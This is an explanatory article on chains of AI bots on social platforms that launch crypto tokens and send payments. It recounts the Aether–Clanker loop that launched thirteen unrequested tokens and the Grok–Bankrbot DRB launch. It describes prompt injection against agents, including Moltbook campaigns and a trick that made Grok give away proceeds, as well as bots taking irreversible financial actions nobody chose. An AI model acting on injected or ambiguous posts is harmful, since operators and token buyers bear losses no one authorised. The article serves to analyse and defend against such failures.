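# Bots prompting bots on social platforms: how chains of AI agents lead to payments and token launches that no one directly chose

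## How a public post becomes a transaction

An AI agent, or bot, is software built on a language model that can take actions such as posting, running code or sending money. Since late 2024, some agents have had accounts on social platforms, where they answer people who address them in public, and a few also control cryptocurrency. When one of these agents treats a post as a request, it may pay someone or create a new tradable asset. The post may come from a person or another agent. This process has led to payments and asset launches on Farcaster, X and Moltbook, and in several cases no one had chosen the payment or asset beforehand.

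Every agent has an operator, the person or company that sets it up, gives it instructions and permissions, and can switch it off. Operators give tasks to agents, which can pass all or part of those tasks to other agents, forming a delegation chain. Within one company, the same people usually control both the agent that passes on a task and the agent that receives it. On a public feed, the two agents' operators may never have heard of each other, and one agent passes the task to the other through text that neither operator wrote.

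### One chain, step by step

Suppose a person asks bot A for a good name for a crypto token about lighthouses. A's software passes the question to a language model and posts the output as a reply. The reply suggests a name and a ticker (the short code traders use to find a token) and tags bot B, which launches tokens on request. B's software monitors the feed for tags, treats A's reply as a command, checks its permissions and signs a transaction. B is the executing agent because it holds the permission to make the transaction. The computers that maintain the blockchain, a shared public ledger, verify the signature and record the transaction, which creates a token that nobody can recall.

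A post goes through several checks before it becomes a transaction, and the platform makes the first. *Behind Farcaster* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Farcaster server accepts a message only after verifying that the account has paid its storage fee and that a key registered to the account signed the message. This check doesn't distinguish a human author from a bot or a thief with a stolen key.

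Agent A usually checks only that someone tagged it and that the question broke no content rule. It doesn't check whether the person wanted a token or just an amusing name.

B mostly checks format. One example is Clanker, a token-launching bot on Farcaster whose rules are public. According to Clanker's *Deploying a Token*, a post must tag the bot and give a name and a ticker, and an image is optional. The bot replies with a link to the finished token, clarifying questions, or a reason for refusing. The questions can include whether the author wants a token at all. This is a check on intent, but Clanker uses it only when it finds the request unclear, and the question goes to the account that posted. If that account is a bot, a second language model answers.

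Finally, the blockchain checks that the signature is valid and that the account holds enough to cover the transaction. All of these checks establish what an account is entitled to do, but not who wanted the token or why. Clanker makes the same distinction for traders in *Verifying the Social Context of Token Deploys*. Because anyone can attach another person's account name to a new token, the company compares the account that made the transaction with those linked to the claimed creator. It warns that a match guarantees nothing about the token's "economic intent or value".

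### Farcaster, X and Moltbook

Farcaster looks like X to its users, who write short posts called casts, but it is an open protocol, a set of published rules for exchanging messages that any program may follow. It runs on thousands of independent servers called hubs, each designed to keep a full copy of everything. Anyone can run a hub or build a client, the app through which people read and post. Accounts are recorded on a blockchain, and their holders can authorise extra keys to post for them, which is convenient for running bots. Registration has cost between $2 and $7. By March 2025, Ye and colleagues had collected about 241 million casts and found just over a million registered accounts.

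Neynar, which sells tools to bot builders, described Farcaster's appeal to them in *Building AI Agents on Farcaster* (2025). It said that access to X's data could cost hundreds or thousands of dollars a month and that X could revoke it, whereas a bot could always post to Farcaster, see every cast and reaction, and find the crypto account linked to each user. Neynar had an obvious interest in saying so, but Farcaster's design is open in the way it described.

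How long it will last is less clear. Neynar bought Farcaster in January 2026 and transferred it in October to Network School, an organisation led by the investor Balaji Srinivasan. *Farcaster acquired by Balaji’s Network School* (The Block, 2026) reports that users of the main app must now accept a code of conduct to keep posting there, and that the new app will require proof that they are human. But the app is only one client, so a human check there does little to stop bots that write to the protocol by another route, unless the new owner also changes the protocol.

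One company runs X, so bots there operate on its terms. X tells developers that users must have explicitly requested any interaction and that automated accounts must be labelled. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that since 23 February 2026, software can reply through X's developer interface only if the original poster has mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts. This blocks bots from replying uninvited to strangers, but it appears to allow the lighthouse chain, because the person mentioned A and A's reply mentioned B, so both may reply. The rule also doesn't restrict what B does with its money.

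Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a forum site similar to Reddit where agents post and humans may only watch. Linking an agent to a human operator is optional, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a program for personal assistants, and they return without anyone prompting them because a file named HEARTBEAT.md lists tasks to check periodically. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) put the population at 2.85 million agents on 3 March 2026. To post, an agent may have to solve an arithmetic problem hidden in garbled text, as the sample instructions in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) show. The puzzle tests whether the poster can read like a language model, but it doesn't identify whose agent is posting, and people have bypassed it.

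Moltbook also ranks posts by votes and pins, which determine the ones an agent sees first. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) points out that votes and pins signal authority and endorsement too. A request can therefore appear to an agent to have broad support.

On all three platforms, a bot can address another bot as easily as a person can. Two companies that want their software to trade would normally agree on a format and exchange credentials, but on a feed the format is ordinary English and the only credential is an @handle. In late 2024, Bankless' *Making Memecoins in Seconds with AI on Farcaster* noted that other AI agents could use Clanker as easily as non-technical people, and gave the example of Aether, a bot that had just done so. Grok and Bankrbot later formed a similar pair on X.

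A post on one network can also lead to a transaction through a bot built for another. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranked Moltbook accounts by how often they sit on the shortest path between other accounts. One account near the top helps agents launch tokens through Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot, and another sends agents tips. The documentation of Base, the blockchain on which most Clanker tokens live, lists a service offering "agent-only token launches for Moltbook" through Clanker.

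### Wallets, launches and market capitalisation

A wallet is an account on a blockchain. Any person or program that can sign for it with its secret key can move its contents. Transfers normally can't be reversed, and there is no bank to appeal to. If an operator gives a bot's software access to the key, the bot's signature is as valid as the operator's. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a financial trade as an example of an irreversible task, which calls for stricter safeguards than drafting an email.

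A token launch creates a new tradable crypto asset. Clanker's *Legacy Deployments* describes the steps in an earlier version of its system. A request creates a fixed supply of 100 billion tokens. Any tokens the creator doesn't reserve go into a pool, an automated market that sells them for WETH, a form of ether (the Ethereum blockchain's currency) that trades like other tokens. Another contract then permanently locks the pool position so that the creator cannot withdraw it.

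The creator's reliable income is a share of the trading fees. Bankless reported that in late 2024 Clanker gave creators 40% of the fees and no tokens. For example, if a pool charges 1% and people trade $1 million of the token, the fees come to $10,000 and the creator gets $4,000, whether the traders made or lost money. According to Clanker's *FAQ*, fees from launches requested in a Farcaster post go to a wallet tied to the posting account. If that account belongs to a bot, the fees therefore go to the bot's wallet.

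Market capitalisation is the latest price of one token multiplied by the number of tokens. A newly launched token can have a market capitalisation without any money behind it. Clanker's default was a starting market capitalisation of 10 ether, before anyone had bought the token and while the pool held no ether. In April 2025 Clanker let developers choose the starting figure, with a minimum of 1 and no maximum, so someone could have launched a token with a market capitalisation of a million ether and no ether in the pool.

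The gap does not close as people buy. Take an idealised pool that holds the entire supply, charges no fees and starts at 10 ether. It sets prices as though it had 10 ether beside the tokens, and every trade keeps the product of the two balances constant. Buyers now put in 90 ether. The notional ether balance goes from 10 to 100, so the token balance must fall to a tenth of what it was, and the price, which is the ratio of the two, rises a hundredfold. The market capitalisation is now 1,000 ether. The pool contains 90. In general, with a starting capitalisation of M₀ and a current one of M, the ether in such a pool is

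√(M₀ × M) − M₀.

A single holder may be able to sell near the quoted price. But if every holder sold back to the pool, they would have only those 90 ether to share, and the first to sell would get far more per token than the last.

Most launches stay too small for this to matter. In late 2024, Bankless counted more than 1,500 Clanker tokens, of which only about 20 had reached a market capitalisation of $100,000.

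### Four ways an action can go unchosen

A person directly chooses an action if they select it and its main details (what, how much, to whom) before it happens. Someone who tags Clanker with a name and a ticker has directly chosen a launch, even if the software fills in the technical settings. So has someone who picks one of ten token ideas written by a bot and tells the bot to launch it. An operator who tells a bot to tip good posts has chosen a rule but has not directly chosen any particular tip.

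Many actions that nobody directly chose are unobjectionable. For example, the owner of a vending machine does not choose each sale. The useful question is how a given action happened without anyone directly choosing it, and there are at least four possibilities.

B announces the token and tags A as its creator. A's software replies whenever someone tags it, so it thanks B and offers another idea. B treats that idea as a new request, and the loop repeats. Each bot is following its own rules correctly. The problem comes from how the two sets of rules combine, which neither operator designed and perhaps neither tested.

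Software can mistake an ambiguous reply for an order, as happened with the lighthouse token. A's reply was a suggestion, a joke, or an explanation of how to launch a token, and B's software parsed it as a command.

In a prompt injection, an outsider places text where an agent will read it, so that the agent treats it as an instruction its operator never gave. This works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's post together as text, with no reliable barrier between them. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people on Moltbook evaded the check meant to keep humans from posting and ran campaigns of posts with embedded prompts. Harper, in *Bulletin live*, a small message board for agents, gives every reader the standard advice: treat posts as data, never as instructions. A launch bot can't fully follow this advice because its function is to obey posts.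 Its operator has to decide which requests from strangers count as authorised, and an outsider uses injection to try to get past that decision. If the injection succeeds, the operator's wallet pays for a result the operator didn't choose, though the outsider may have chosen every detail of it.

In an *execution error*, somebody chose an action, but the software carried out a different one. For example, it might misplace a decimal point or confuse a number of tokens with a number of dollars.

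These causes can overlap, since an outsider can exploit an ambiguity and an ambiguous reply can start a loop. Identifying the main cause still matters because the remedies differ. A confirmation message might have prevented the lighthouse token launch, but it would do little against a loop in which each bot readily confirms the other's requests.

### How a misunderstanding travels

The idea of a "zone of indifference" helps explain why B does not balk at an odd request. Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, used the term in 1938 for the range of orders an employee carries out without questioning them. Tomašev and colleagues apply it to AI agents. They argue that an agent's zone currently covers whatever its safety training and its operator's instructions do not forbid. As chains grow longer, each agent can then act as "an unthinking router" and pass a small mismatch of intent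 on to the next.

A token's name and ticker are not dangerous content, so filters for abuse or weapons have no reason to block a launch. The hand-off between agents also removes signs of doubt. If agent A writes "maybe something like Lantern, ticker LNTN?", agent B's software picks out the name and ticker but has no field for "maybe". Any agent that later responds to B's announcement sees a finished token, with even less indication that nobody asked for one.

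Suppose, using invented numbers, that each hand-off preserves the original intent 95% of the time, and that hand-offs succeed or fail independently. Five hand-offs would then preserve it with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Nearly a quarter of the chains would lose the original intent, even though each hand-off looks reliable.

The links probably don't fail independently, though, because many agents run on the same few language models, and a phrase that misleads one tends to mislead the next. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that failures become more correlated when people delegate to agents that are too alike. Oddly, this correlation raises the chain's average success rate. If all five links fail on exactly the same 5% of requests, the chain succeeds 95% of the time. As long as each link succeeds 95% of the time, the chain's success rate must lie between 75% and 95% whatever the correlation,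 and independent failures put it near the bottom of that range. But correlation makes a second agent less useful as a check, because an agent that shares its predecessor's blind spot will not catch its predecessor's mistake.

Later agents in a real chain see less of the original conversation, so they may be less reliable than the 95% assumed for every link. If reliability fell by five percentage points at each step, from 95% at the first link to 75% at the fifth, the chain would preserve the intent only 44% of the time. The 95% figure does not apply to attackers at all, because they look for requests that fail instead of sending typical ones.

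### Many hands

If people buy the lighthouse token and lose their money, each party behind the launch can truthfully describe their own part in a way that sounds harmless. The person at the start only asked for a name, A's operator built a bot that answers questions, B's operator built a bot that launches what people ask for, and the platform carried the posts. This is an accountability gap, in which harm has occurred but no person or organisation clearly has to answer for it or repair it.

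The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about government, where many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, which makes it hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Chains of bots differ from a ministry in two ways. Everyone who contributes to a ministry's decision could have refused, whereas software performed the two decisive steps in the lighthouse chain, A's tag and B's signature. The evidence is also much better than in most ministries, since the posts are public and the ledger shows which wallet signed and when. Investigators can often reconstruct what happened down to the second and still disagree about whose act it was. Tomašev and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the lack, as yet, of a settled way to tie authority to responsibility when people delegate to AI,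 as delegation among people does.

Thompson thought each official should still answer personally for their own contribution, including for what they knew or should have known about where it would lead. Applied to bots, this shifts attention from the moment of the transaction, when perhaps no person was watching, to the earlier moments when people gave B the key to a wallet, decided whose posts it would obey, and decided whether to limit its spending.

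## Aether and Clanker on Farcaster: two bots launch thirteen tokens in half an hour

On 8 November 2024, a Farcaster user asked one bot to launch a token through another. Within about three and a half hours the two bots had launched that token, a second one by mistake, and thirteen more that nobody had asked for.

The first bot, Aether, was a few weeks old. Its operator, a developer known as Martin, had built it for Higher, an online community with its own token, HIGHER. According to the description of a podcast episode from the day before the launches, *Building Autonomous Ethereum Agents with Aether and $HIGHER Creator Martin* (2024), Aether was semi-autonomous, and anyone could get a reply by mentioning its account. By then, Aether had also learned, with users' help, to offer bounties in HIGHER and pay them by posting to two other bots, Bountycast and Paybot.

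Clanker, the second bot, went live that same day. In *Post-Clank Clarity*, Jack Dishman, one of its two makers, recalls that they first spent about a month on a tool that would launch a coin once roughly three people had endorsed it. Then the other maker, known as Proxy, got caught up in the hype around Aether and proposed a "rogue bot that would launch random coins". The bot they released needed only one post to launch a coin. Under the earlier design, Aether would have needed endorsements from about two other accounts.

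At least in the version of Clanker running by March 2025, a language model read posts that tagged the bot, wrote the replies and decided whether to attach a launch command, which ordinary code then carried out. Clanker's makers also gave the bot a gloomy, philosophical manner, which gave it material to post when nobody was asking for a token.

### One request, two tokens

Clanker launched its own token, CLANKER, at 20:43 UTC. Soon afterwards, a user called naaate asked Aether to think of a good name, a symbol and an image idea for a token, and then deploy it by tagging Clanker. Five months later, in *Lum*, naaate described making the suggestion while "only half-paying attention".

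Clanker created a token called Cosmic Meme before Aether had proposed anything. According to naaate, the token was meant to herald the one Aether was about to produce. A post by naaate probably triggered this, because it contained Clanker's handle although it was addressed to Aether. The post gave no name or ticker, and Clanker supplied both without asking for clarification.

Aether then proposed Luminous, with the ticker LUM, as "a token that represents the collective brilliance of human-ai collaboration". Clanker launched it at 22:10:51 UTC.

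naaate decided that there should be a token and that Clanker should launch it. Aether's software supplied the name, ticker, slogan and image idea, and Clanker's developers had already decided how launches worked. By the definition used here, naaate did not directly choose LUM, because the request left open what the token would be, though LUM was a reasonable response to it.

It is unclear how far the two bots "collaborated". Penn 風と (2024), a LUM holder, mentions in the admiring essay *Behind LUM, it may be an experiment by the Coinbase team itself* that Aether took Clanker for a project's account, not another AI. If so, Aether was following naaate's instructions for using a service, much as it already used Paybot.

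### The night of the thirteen tokens

The fullest account of what happened next is *Sorry, I set off the AI agents*, by ting, the user who set it off. Another user's question led Aether to discover that Clanker was an AI, ting writes, and the two bots then disagreed in public about collaboration. Finding this funny, ting quoted the exchange in a Farcaster channel called /collaborate. The quote post eventually drew more than 100 replies from the two bots.

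Aether kept writing about collaboration and calling Clanker a paradox. Clanker kept replying that its sole purpose was to deploy tokens, but also asked whether there was "more to life than waiting for humans to find meaning in blockchain contradictions". After about 71 posts, Aether quoted the exchange in its own channel with a comment on the paradoxes Clanker embodied, and the first token of the night followed. About 18 posts later, Aether quoted the exchange again, and many more launches followed.

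| Time on 9 November (UTC) | Tokens launched |
|---|---|
| 01:10:17 | PARADOX |
| 01:18:01 to 01:24:41 | WISDOM, KOANS, WONDER, PTRN, RFLCT, AUTHENTIC, PURPOSE, ESSENCE |
| 01:35:25 to 01:38:25 | METAPHYSICS, TENSION, ENLIGHTENMENT, TREASURY |

The 18 or so posts between PARADOX and WISDOM took just under eight minutes, or about 26 seconds each, so a post and its reply took about 52 seconds. The last six tokens of the middle run came between 40 and 52 seconds apart, which means that almost every exchange was producing a token by then.

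Nobody seems to have checked the output. Three of the last four tokens have a stray dollar sign in the ticker, probably because Aether wrote the symbols in the usual style ("$TENSION") and Clanker's software copied the sign. ting cannot explain the gap of nearly eleven minutes before those four tokens and warns that the list may be missing a few, so thirteen is a minimum. By 14 November there were five duplicates of PARADOX, two of WONDER and one each of WISDOM and ESSENCE. ting told readers to check a token's address before relying on its name, but the same article gives two different addresses for TREASURY.

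Aether then requested the tokens DENY, REVELATION and TRUTH, but Clanker did not launch them. According to ting, "they had to shut down" Clanker to stop the loop, where "they" presumably means Clanker's developers. Martin found out afterwards what Aether had done.

### Why saying goodbye did not work

Aether made several attempts to end the conversation. A small model shows why they failed. Let R be the average number of new bot replies that each bot post causes. One post leads to R replies, those lead to R² more, and so on. When R is below 1, the expected total number of posts, including the first, is

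1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R).

That comes to 2 posts when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At R = 1 the sum grows without limit.

If two bots always answer each other exactly once, R stays at 1 and the exchange continues until something outside stops it. The content of the posts makes no difference, because even a goodbye gets a reply. R falls only when a bot doesn't reply. Clanker replies even when it refuses to launch a token, and its documentation doesn't list silence among its possible responses to a tag.

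The length of the exchange suggests that the bots almost always answered each other. If each post had a 90% chance of getting a reply, a chain of 71 replies would occur about once in 1,800 attempts. With a 99% chance, it would occur about half the time.

R can also rise above 1. Aether replied in the thread and also quoted Clanker's posts in new posts, each of which gave Clanker something else to answer. WISDOM and KOANS have the same timestamp to the second, which suggests that two branches of the conversation were running at once. If one in ten of Aether's turns had opened an extra branch that continued like the first, traffic would have grown by 10% a round and doubled in about seven rounds, or about six minutes at that night's pace. The launches did not speed up in that way, so R was probably near 1 most of the time.

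The model also bears on who could have prevented the loop. Let *a* be the average number of Clanker replies to each Aether post, and *c* the average number of Aether replies to each Clanker post. Each full round multiplies the traffic by *a* × *c*, so

R = √(*a* × *c*).

If Martin had set Aether to ignore one in five of Clanker's posts while Clanker kept answering everything (*c* = 0.8, *a* = 1), the exchange would have ended after five rounds on average. The same change to Clanker instead would have had the same effect, so either operator could have stopped the loop without the other's agreement and without even knowing what the other bot was. This is useful because an operator cannot test a bot against every other bot it might meet on a public feed, and researchers have since recorded reply loops between agents in laboratory studies too.

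A fixed reply limit is simpler. If each bot could have answered the same account only five times in a thread, the exchange would have stopped at about ten posts, well before PARADOX, which came after about 71. But each of Aether's quote posts began a new thread, which would have reset the count. The limit would have to cover replies between two accounts across all threads, over a period such as a day.

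A launch quota would have capped the number of tokens without stopping the conversation. Its effect would have depended on when the count reset, which an operator might overlook. A quota of one token per account in any 24 hours would have blocked all thirteen, because Aether had already launched LUM at 22:10 UTC on 8 November. A daily quota that reset at midnight UTC would have allowed PARADOX and blocked the other twelve. So would a quota of one token per hour, because all thirteen came within 29 minutes.

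Two common objections to quotas carry little weight here. Quotas inconvenience people who have a reason to launch several tokens, and a determined person can get round them by registering more accounts, but Aether was not trying to evade anything. By March 2025 Clanker had a safeguard against processing the same request twice, but it would not have helped because each of Aether's posts was a new request with a new name.

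### Was PARADOX "unprompted by a human"?

ting asks whether PARADOX might be the first AI-to-AI token launch "unprompted by a human". In one sense the description fits. ting's chronology includes no person who asked for PARADOX, suggested its name or told Aether to use Clanker that night. The table shows how this differs from the two earlier launches.

| | Cosmic Meme | LUM | The thirteen |
|---|---|---|---|
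| Who asked for a token? | naaate, but not for this one | naaate | No person |
| Who picked Clanker? | naaate | naaate | Aether's software |
| Where did the name come from? | Clanker's software | Aether's software | Aether's software |

People had nevertheless prompted the conversation. One user's question led Aether to recognise Clanker as an AI, and ting's quote post set off the flood of replies. ting did not know the post would do this, and the article's title is an apology for it.

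Clanker's developers chose to have it steer conversations towards token launches, although they chose none of the tokens. One joke about the launch was that readers could learn sales tactics from Clanker, which "broke down" Aether and convinced it to launch. Clanker was still steering conversations this way in March 2025. When Aether commented on an article about Clanker, the bot replied that it remembered LUM and invited Aether to provide another name and symbol. A bot that answers every remark with an invitation to launch will eventually get a reply that looks like an order, especially from another bot that always answers.

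On this view, no bot ever acts unprompted, since a person wrote the instructions for all of them, so calling a bot's action "unprompted" is not very informative. It is more informative to say that people caused the exchange and built the bots to behave as they did, but no person directly chose PARADOX or the twelve tokens after it. The claim to be first is harder to check, and it mattered commercially because a token's place in history was part of its appeal. In *The Cambrian Explosion of Tokens*, Bet describes searching for Clanker's first token and finding 14 launched before CLANKER, most of them experiments. Which one counted as first depended on whether "first" meant the first created or the first that anyone could trade. Bet still bought a few as collectibles.

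### Where the money went

Reports of LUM's peak market capitalisation differ. *How did two unmonitored AI agents create the LUM token* (Chase B, 2024) put it at $70 million within five days, and Bankless reported $80 million within a week. Haig's *Clanker Gives Rise To AI Memecoin Boom On Base* cited a lower all-time high of $56.5 million, recorded by the price tracker CoinGecko on 23 November. The trackers may have used different data, or CoinGecko may have started following LUM after an earlier peak.

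The earlier formula for an idealised pool gives a rough idea of how much money stood behind these figures. Suppose LUM started at 10 ether, Clanker's later default, and that one ether was worth about $3,000, roughly its price that month. A capitalisation of $70 million is then about 23,300 ether, and the pool would hold

√(10 × 23,300) − 10 ≈ 473 ether,

or about $1.4 million. That is 2% of the headline figure.

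LUM's market value had fallen to $36.4 million when Haig wrote in late November, and to about $1.1 million by March 2025. Someone who bought at the peak CoinGecko recorded and held until March had lost about 98%. None of the thirteen tokens from the loop was among the Clanker tokens worth more than $1 million that month.

This does not mean that $55 million disappeared, because traders as a group can lose only what they pay in fees and what they leave in the pool. The rest of each late buyer's loss went to earlier buyers who sold in time. People who hear about such a token first tend to do better than those who read about it in the news, and LUM's price had already risen sharply by the time articles about it appeared.

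naaate writes that LUM's trading fees went to Aether, but the fee share cannot have been the reason for launching LUM. According to Dishman, the team only started sending fees to requesters after Clanker had opened, and Haig reports that Proxy announced the 40% share on 26 November, more than two weeks after LUM's launch. Martin controlled Aether's software and so was in practice best placed to decide what happened to the money.

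Clanker's developers earned money from every token that people traded. By 26 November the bot had generated $7.1 million in total fees. Joe (2024), in *clanker, the "hot meme generator" on Base*, put its revenue at $4.2 million, close to the 60% of fees that Clanker kept.

In the comments under ting's article, Aether also praised the documentation and offered ting 100 HIGHER as thanks. When ting accepted, Aether tagged Paybot with the amount and the recipient. As with LUM, one bot ordered a transaction by addressing another in public. This time ting had agreed first, but Aether's software had chosen the recipient and the amount.

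### A token with no team

LUM had no company or founder behind it, which its admirers considered a strength. Penn 風と put "No team" at the top of a list of its advantages, along with the lack of a marketing budget and of any central point of contact. They had a point, because founders of new tokens often keep a large share and sell it to later buyers, and nobody had set aside a founder's share of LUM. But a token without a team also has nobody who owes its buyers information, effort or an explanation. Without an official explanation, Penn 風と offered a theory that LUM was an experiment by Coinbase, the company behind the Base blockchain. naaate, replying to "conspiracy theories" in general, said there had been no grand plan.

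The community looked to naaate, who at first avoided setting up an official website or an X account but then accepted what naaate calls a "semi-official role". The role grew to include art and writing contests, a podcast and further tokens. Some holders complained about the new tokens because they wanted any new value to go to LUM. naaate defended the tokens, admitted to perhaps missing the chance to keep up LUM's early momentum, and promised to stay involved while reserving the right to step back.

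naaate had made one casual request, had not picked the name and did not receive the fees, yet was answering the kind of questions shareholders ask a company's directors. naaate had no duty to the token's holders beyond what naaate chose to accept, and naaate's role did not extend to the thirteen tokens.

Clanker's developers are the people most plausibly responsible for the loop. They let any account launch a token with one post, set no effective limit on launches, and took a share of the trading. They could also switch the bot off, but apparently did so only after it had created thirteen tokens. In their defence, it was the bot's first day. Dishman describes the period as building a ladder while climbing it, with new tokens arriving so quickly that the website needed extra pages to list them. The user ting only quoted a funny conversation. Martin could have limited Aether's replies but had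 less reason to expect this outcome, because Clanker did not exist when Martin built Aether.

### Creative partner or sales pitch?

Enthusiasts took the episode as a sign of what AI agents would do together. Chase B called it the first time that two agents had created something of economic value "without any human intervention", but the same article quotes naaate's request in full. naaate claimed, more modestly and more convincingly, that several agents had developed a simple human intention into something larger. That describes LUM fairly well. naaate had no particular token in mind and liked the one that Aether came up with, which matched the outlook of the Higher community.

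The description fits the thirteen tokens much less well. Their names came from the bots' conversation, and ting found the result hilarious and thought-provoking, but the tokens did not grow out of anyone's wish for one. If the LUM launch was a collaboration because a person loosely intended it, the loop that launched the thirteen that same night was not.

Some of LUM's supporters hoped to reduce people's role further. *What is /luminous?*, a plan for the community's own bot, proposed a bot that would find and prompt other bots without the user having to name them, "unlike $lum's inception". The plan also suggested a protocol for messages between bots and a blockchain for payments between them, with LUM as the currency. These proposals would have made it even harder for people to know which bot was about to act on a request.

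A sceptic would say the affair was a novelty that helped to sell speculative tokens. Much of the evidence for this view comes from people who enjoyed the episode. naaate called the bot-to-bot launch "technically not a very remarkable feat", valuable mainly as a symbol. ting told readers that the tokens had no intrinsic value. Bet observed that as new tokens kept arriving, people moved on from each one sooner, and that picking the right one early was almost impossible. Several of the writers also owned the tokens they wrote about. ting disclosed small holdings of CLANKER and LUM, and Penn 風と ended with the case for a higher LUM price.

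The sceptics explain the market better. LUM did nothing that other tokens couldn't do, and its main appeal was the story of how it was created. That story would have sold tokens just as well if the bots had played a smaller part in it. This doesn't show that anyone planned the episode to make money, and the timing of the fee share suggests that no one did.

### Clanker after 2024

The publicity helped Clanker far more than it helped LUM. By March 2025 people and bots had launched about 167,000 tokens through it, including DRB, which came out of an exchange between Grok and Bankrbot on X. In May 2025 Clanker cut ties with Proxy, whom others had identified as a developer involved in a $350,000 theft at an earlier project in 2022. The Defiant, a crypto news site, notes that the funds were later returned and that there is no evidence Proxy did anything wrong at Clanker.

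That autumn, Rainbow, which makes an Ethereum wallet, offered to buy Clanker and published the offer after Clanker turned it down. The Block's *Clanker founder rejects Rainbow's offer to acquire Base token launchpad* reports that the price of CLANKER jumped from $28 to $48 on the news before settling at $33. Farcaster acquired Clanker in October 2025. Omelchenko's *CLANKER Jumps 350% After Farcaster Acquires the AI Token Launchpad* reports a new high of nearly $143 on 26 October.

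Farcaster announced that two-thirds of Clanker's fees would be used to buy and hold CLANKER, with the rest reserved for taxes. The Clanker team also burned, or permanently destroyed, the other tokens it had accumulated as fees. Rainbow would have given those tokens to CLANKER holders, which would have caused mass selling, according to Bankless' *Farcaster's Building Season Is in Full Swing*.

Another change in November 2025 let creators claim or burn the fees that older launches had collected in their own tokens (Farcaster, 2025). Aether was presumably the creator of the tokens it had requested, so somebody would have to make that choice for the bot or let the bot make it.

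Neynar acquired Clanker when it bought Farcaster in January 2026. Rish and Manan (2026), in *Neynar is acquiring Farcaster*, said that Dishman and part of the Clanker team would join them, and denied rumours that Clanker would close. Business then collapsed. The Defiant's *Neynar Seeks a New Owner for Farcaster Seven Months After Buying It* put protocol fees at $35.43 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $376,740 in the third, which had not yet ended.

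When Neynar passed Farcaster to Network School in October 2026, Neynar's announcement did not mention Clanker. The Block reports that the hosts of a Farcaster show said Neynar's co-founder Rish was considering splitting Clanker off and finding a different buyer for it.

In the meantime, Clanker had begun advertising launches by bots as a feature. Its documentation now offers ready-made instructions that an operator can add to an agent with a single prompt, so that the agent can deploy and manage its own token. The pools for the tokens from November 2024 are contracts on the Base blockchain, so people can go on trading LUM and PARADOX whoever ends up owning the service, even if nobody is running the bot that launched them.

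## Grok and Bankrbot on X: an accidental token, a safeguard and its loss

On 7 March 2025, four months after Aether and Clanker launched their first tokens, another pair of bots, Grok and Bankrbot, created a token on X called DebtReliefBot, or DRB. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly to people who mention its account. Bankrbot, run by a company called Bankr, buys, sells and sends tokens for people who tag it in a post, and launches new ones through Clanker. Within hours of DRB's creation, someone tricked Grok into giving away the first proceeds. Bankr then made its bot ignore Grok. Bankr later lost this safeguard when it rewrote its software, and in May 2026 an outsider used the same weakness to take far more.

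### Who ordered DebtReliefBot?

Accounts of the launch differ on who ordered it. Peaster (2025), in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, writes that a user asked Grok for a name and then deployed the token through Bankr. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) reports that Bankrbot acted on Grok's reply. *From Terminal to Timeline* (2025), a case study by Privy, which supplies Bankr's wallets, says that someone only asked Grok about tokens on the Base blockchain, and Grok launched one for itself to help pay off the US national debt.

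BlockTempo (2025), a Chinese-language crypto news site, reports that the user, known as domin, asked Grok to recommend a name and also told Bankr to deploy the token once Grok had replied. This detail reconciles the first two accounts. ForkLog (2025) reproduces Grok's reply, which begins: "For BankrBot deployment, suggest 'DebtReliefBot' as the name and 'DRB' as the ticker." Each X post's ID includes the time it was posted. The IDs in Peaster's links show that Grok replied at 09:58 UTC and Bankrbot posted about the launch 76 seconds later.

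domin decided that Bankr should make a token, and Grok's reply supplied the name and ticker. Without that reply, domin's instruction could not have produced DRB. The reply on its own reads like advice to a person about what to tell Bankrbot. As with LUM, a person wanted a token but did not directly choose this one.

The accident was that Grok became the token's creator. Bankrbot's software treated the reply as a request from Grok's account, so the creator's share of the trading fees went to Grok rather than domin. Nobody at xAI had asked for this, and there is no sign that domin had either.

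At least one other person helped. The Block reports that an account then had to hold 5 million BNKR, Bankr's own token, before it could launch anything. BlockTempo put the cost at about $1,600. Grok's wallet did not hold enough, so a member of Bankr's community sent it the tokens, which gave Grok's account a permission that xAI had not sought. If Bankrbot's post at 09:59 announced the finished token, this person either had just over a minute to act or had prepared the wallet beforehand.

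### A wallet that xAI had not asked for

Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot. Privy describes these as server wallets, which it manages so that the user never has to handle a secret key. Bankrbot has delegated authority to make transactions from them. The account holder can use the wallet by posting an instruction to Bankrbot or by signing in to Bankr's website with the same X login.

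On most accounts, whoever knows the password also writes the posts. Presumably only a few xAI employees can sign in to Grok's account, but anyone on X can influence what it posts. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025, and found that it answered about 62% of requests over a three-month period. At that rate, it would have published about 4.4 million replies that week, or about seven a second. Half of the replies they sampled had 20 views or fewer after two days, so an unusual reply could easily go unnoticed.

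Bankr's founder, who goes by Deployer, counted $270,000 in fees in the wallet after three days, according to ForkLog. Peaster put the total above $600,000 a week after the launch, and mleejr, in *Grok's Million Dollar Moment is Loading*, reported that it was close to $1 million by 31 March. BlockTempo gives the creator's share as 40% of a 1% fee, or 0.4% of each trade, so $600,000 in fees would correspond to $150 million of trades. The Block gives the rate as 0.25%, which would mean $240 million.

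Some of this money was unsold DRB valued at its quoted price, because Clanker paid fees partly in ether and partly in the token itself. By the end of March 2025, Grok's wallet held about 1.2% of all DRB, according to mleejr.

### Seventeen tokens and a sales pitch

Other users saw the launch and asked Grok for more names, which led to another 16 tokens. According to BlockTempo, one user asked for a dog-themed token and got Pawsome. Another asked for an official mascot and got Grokster, which briefly reached a market capitalisation of $10.3 million before falling to $3.6 million.

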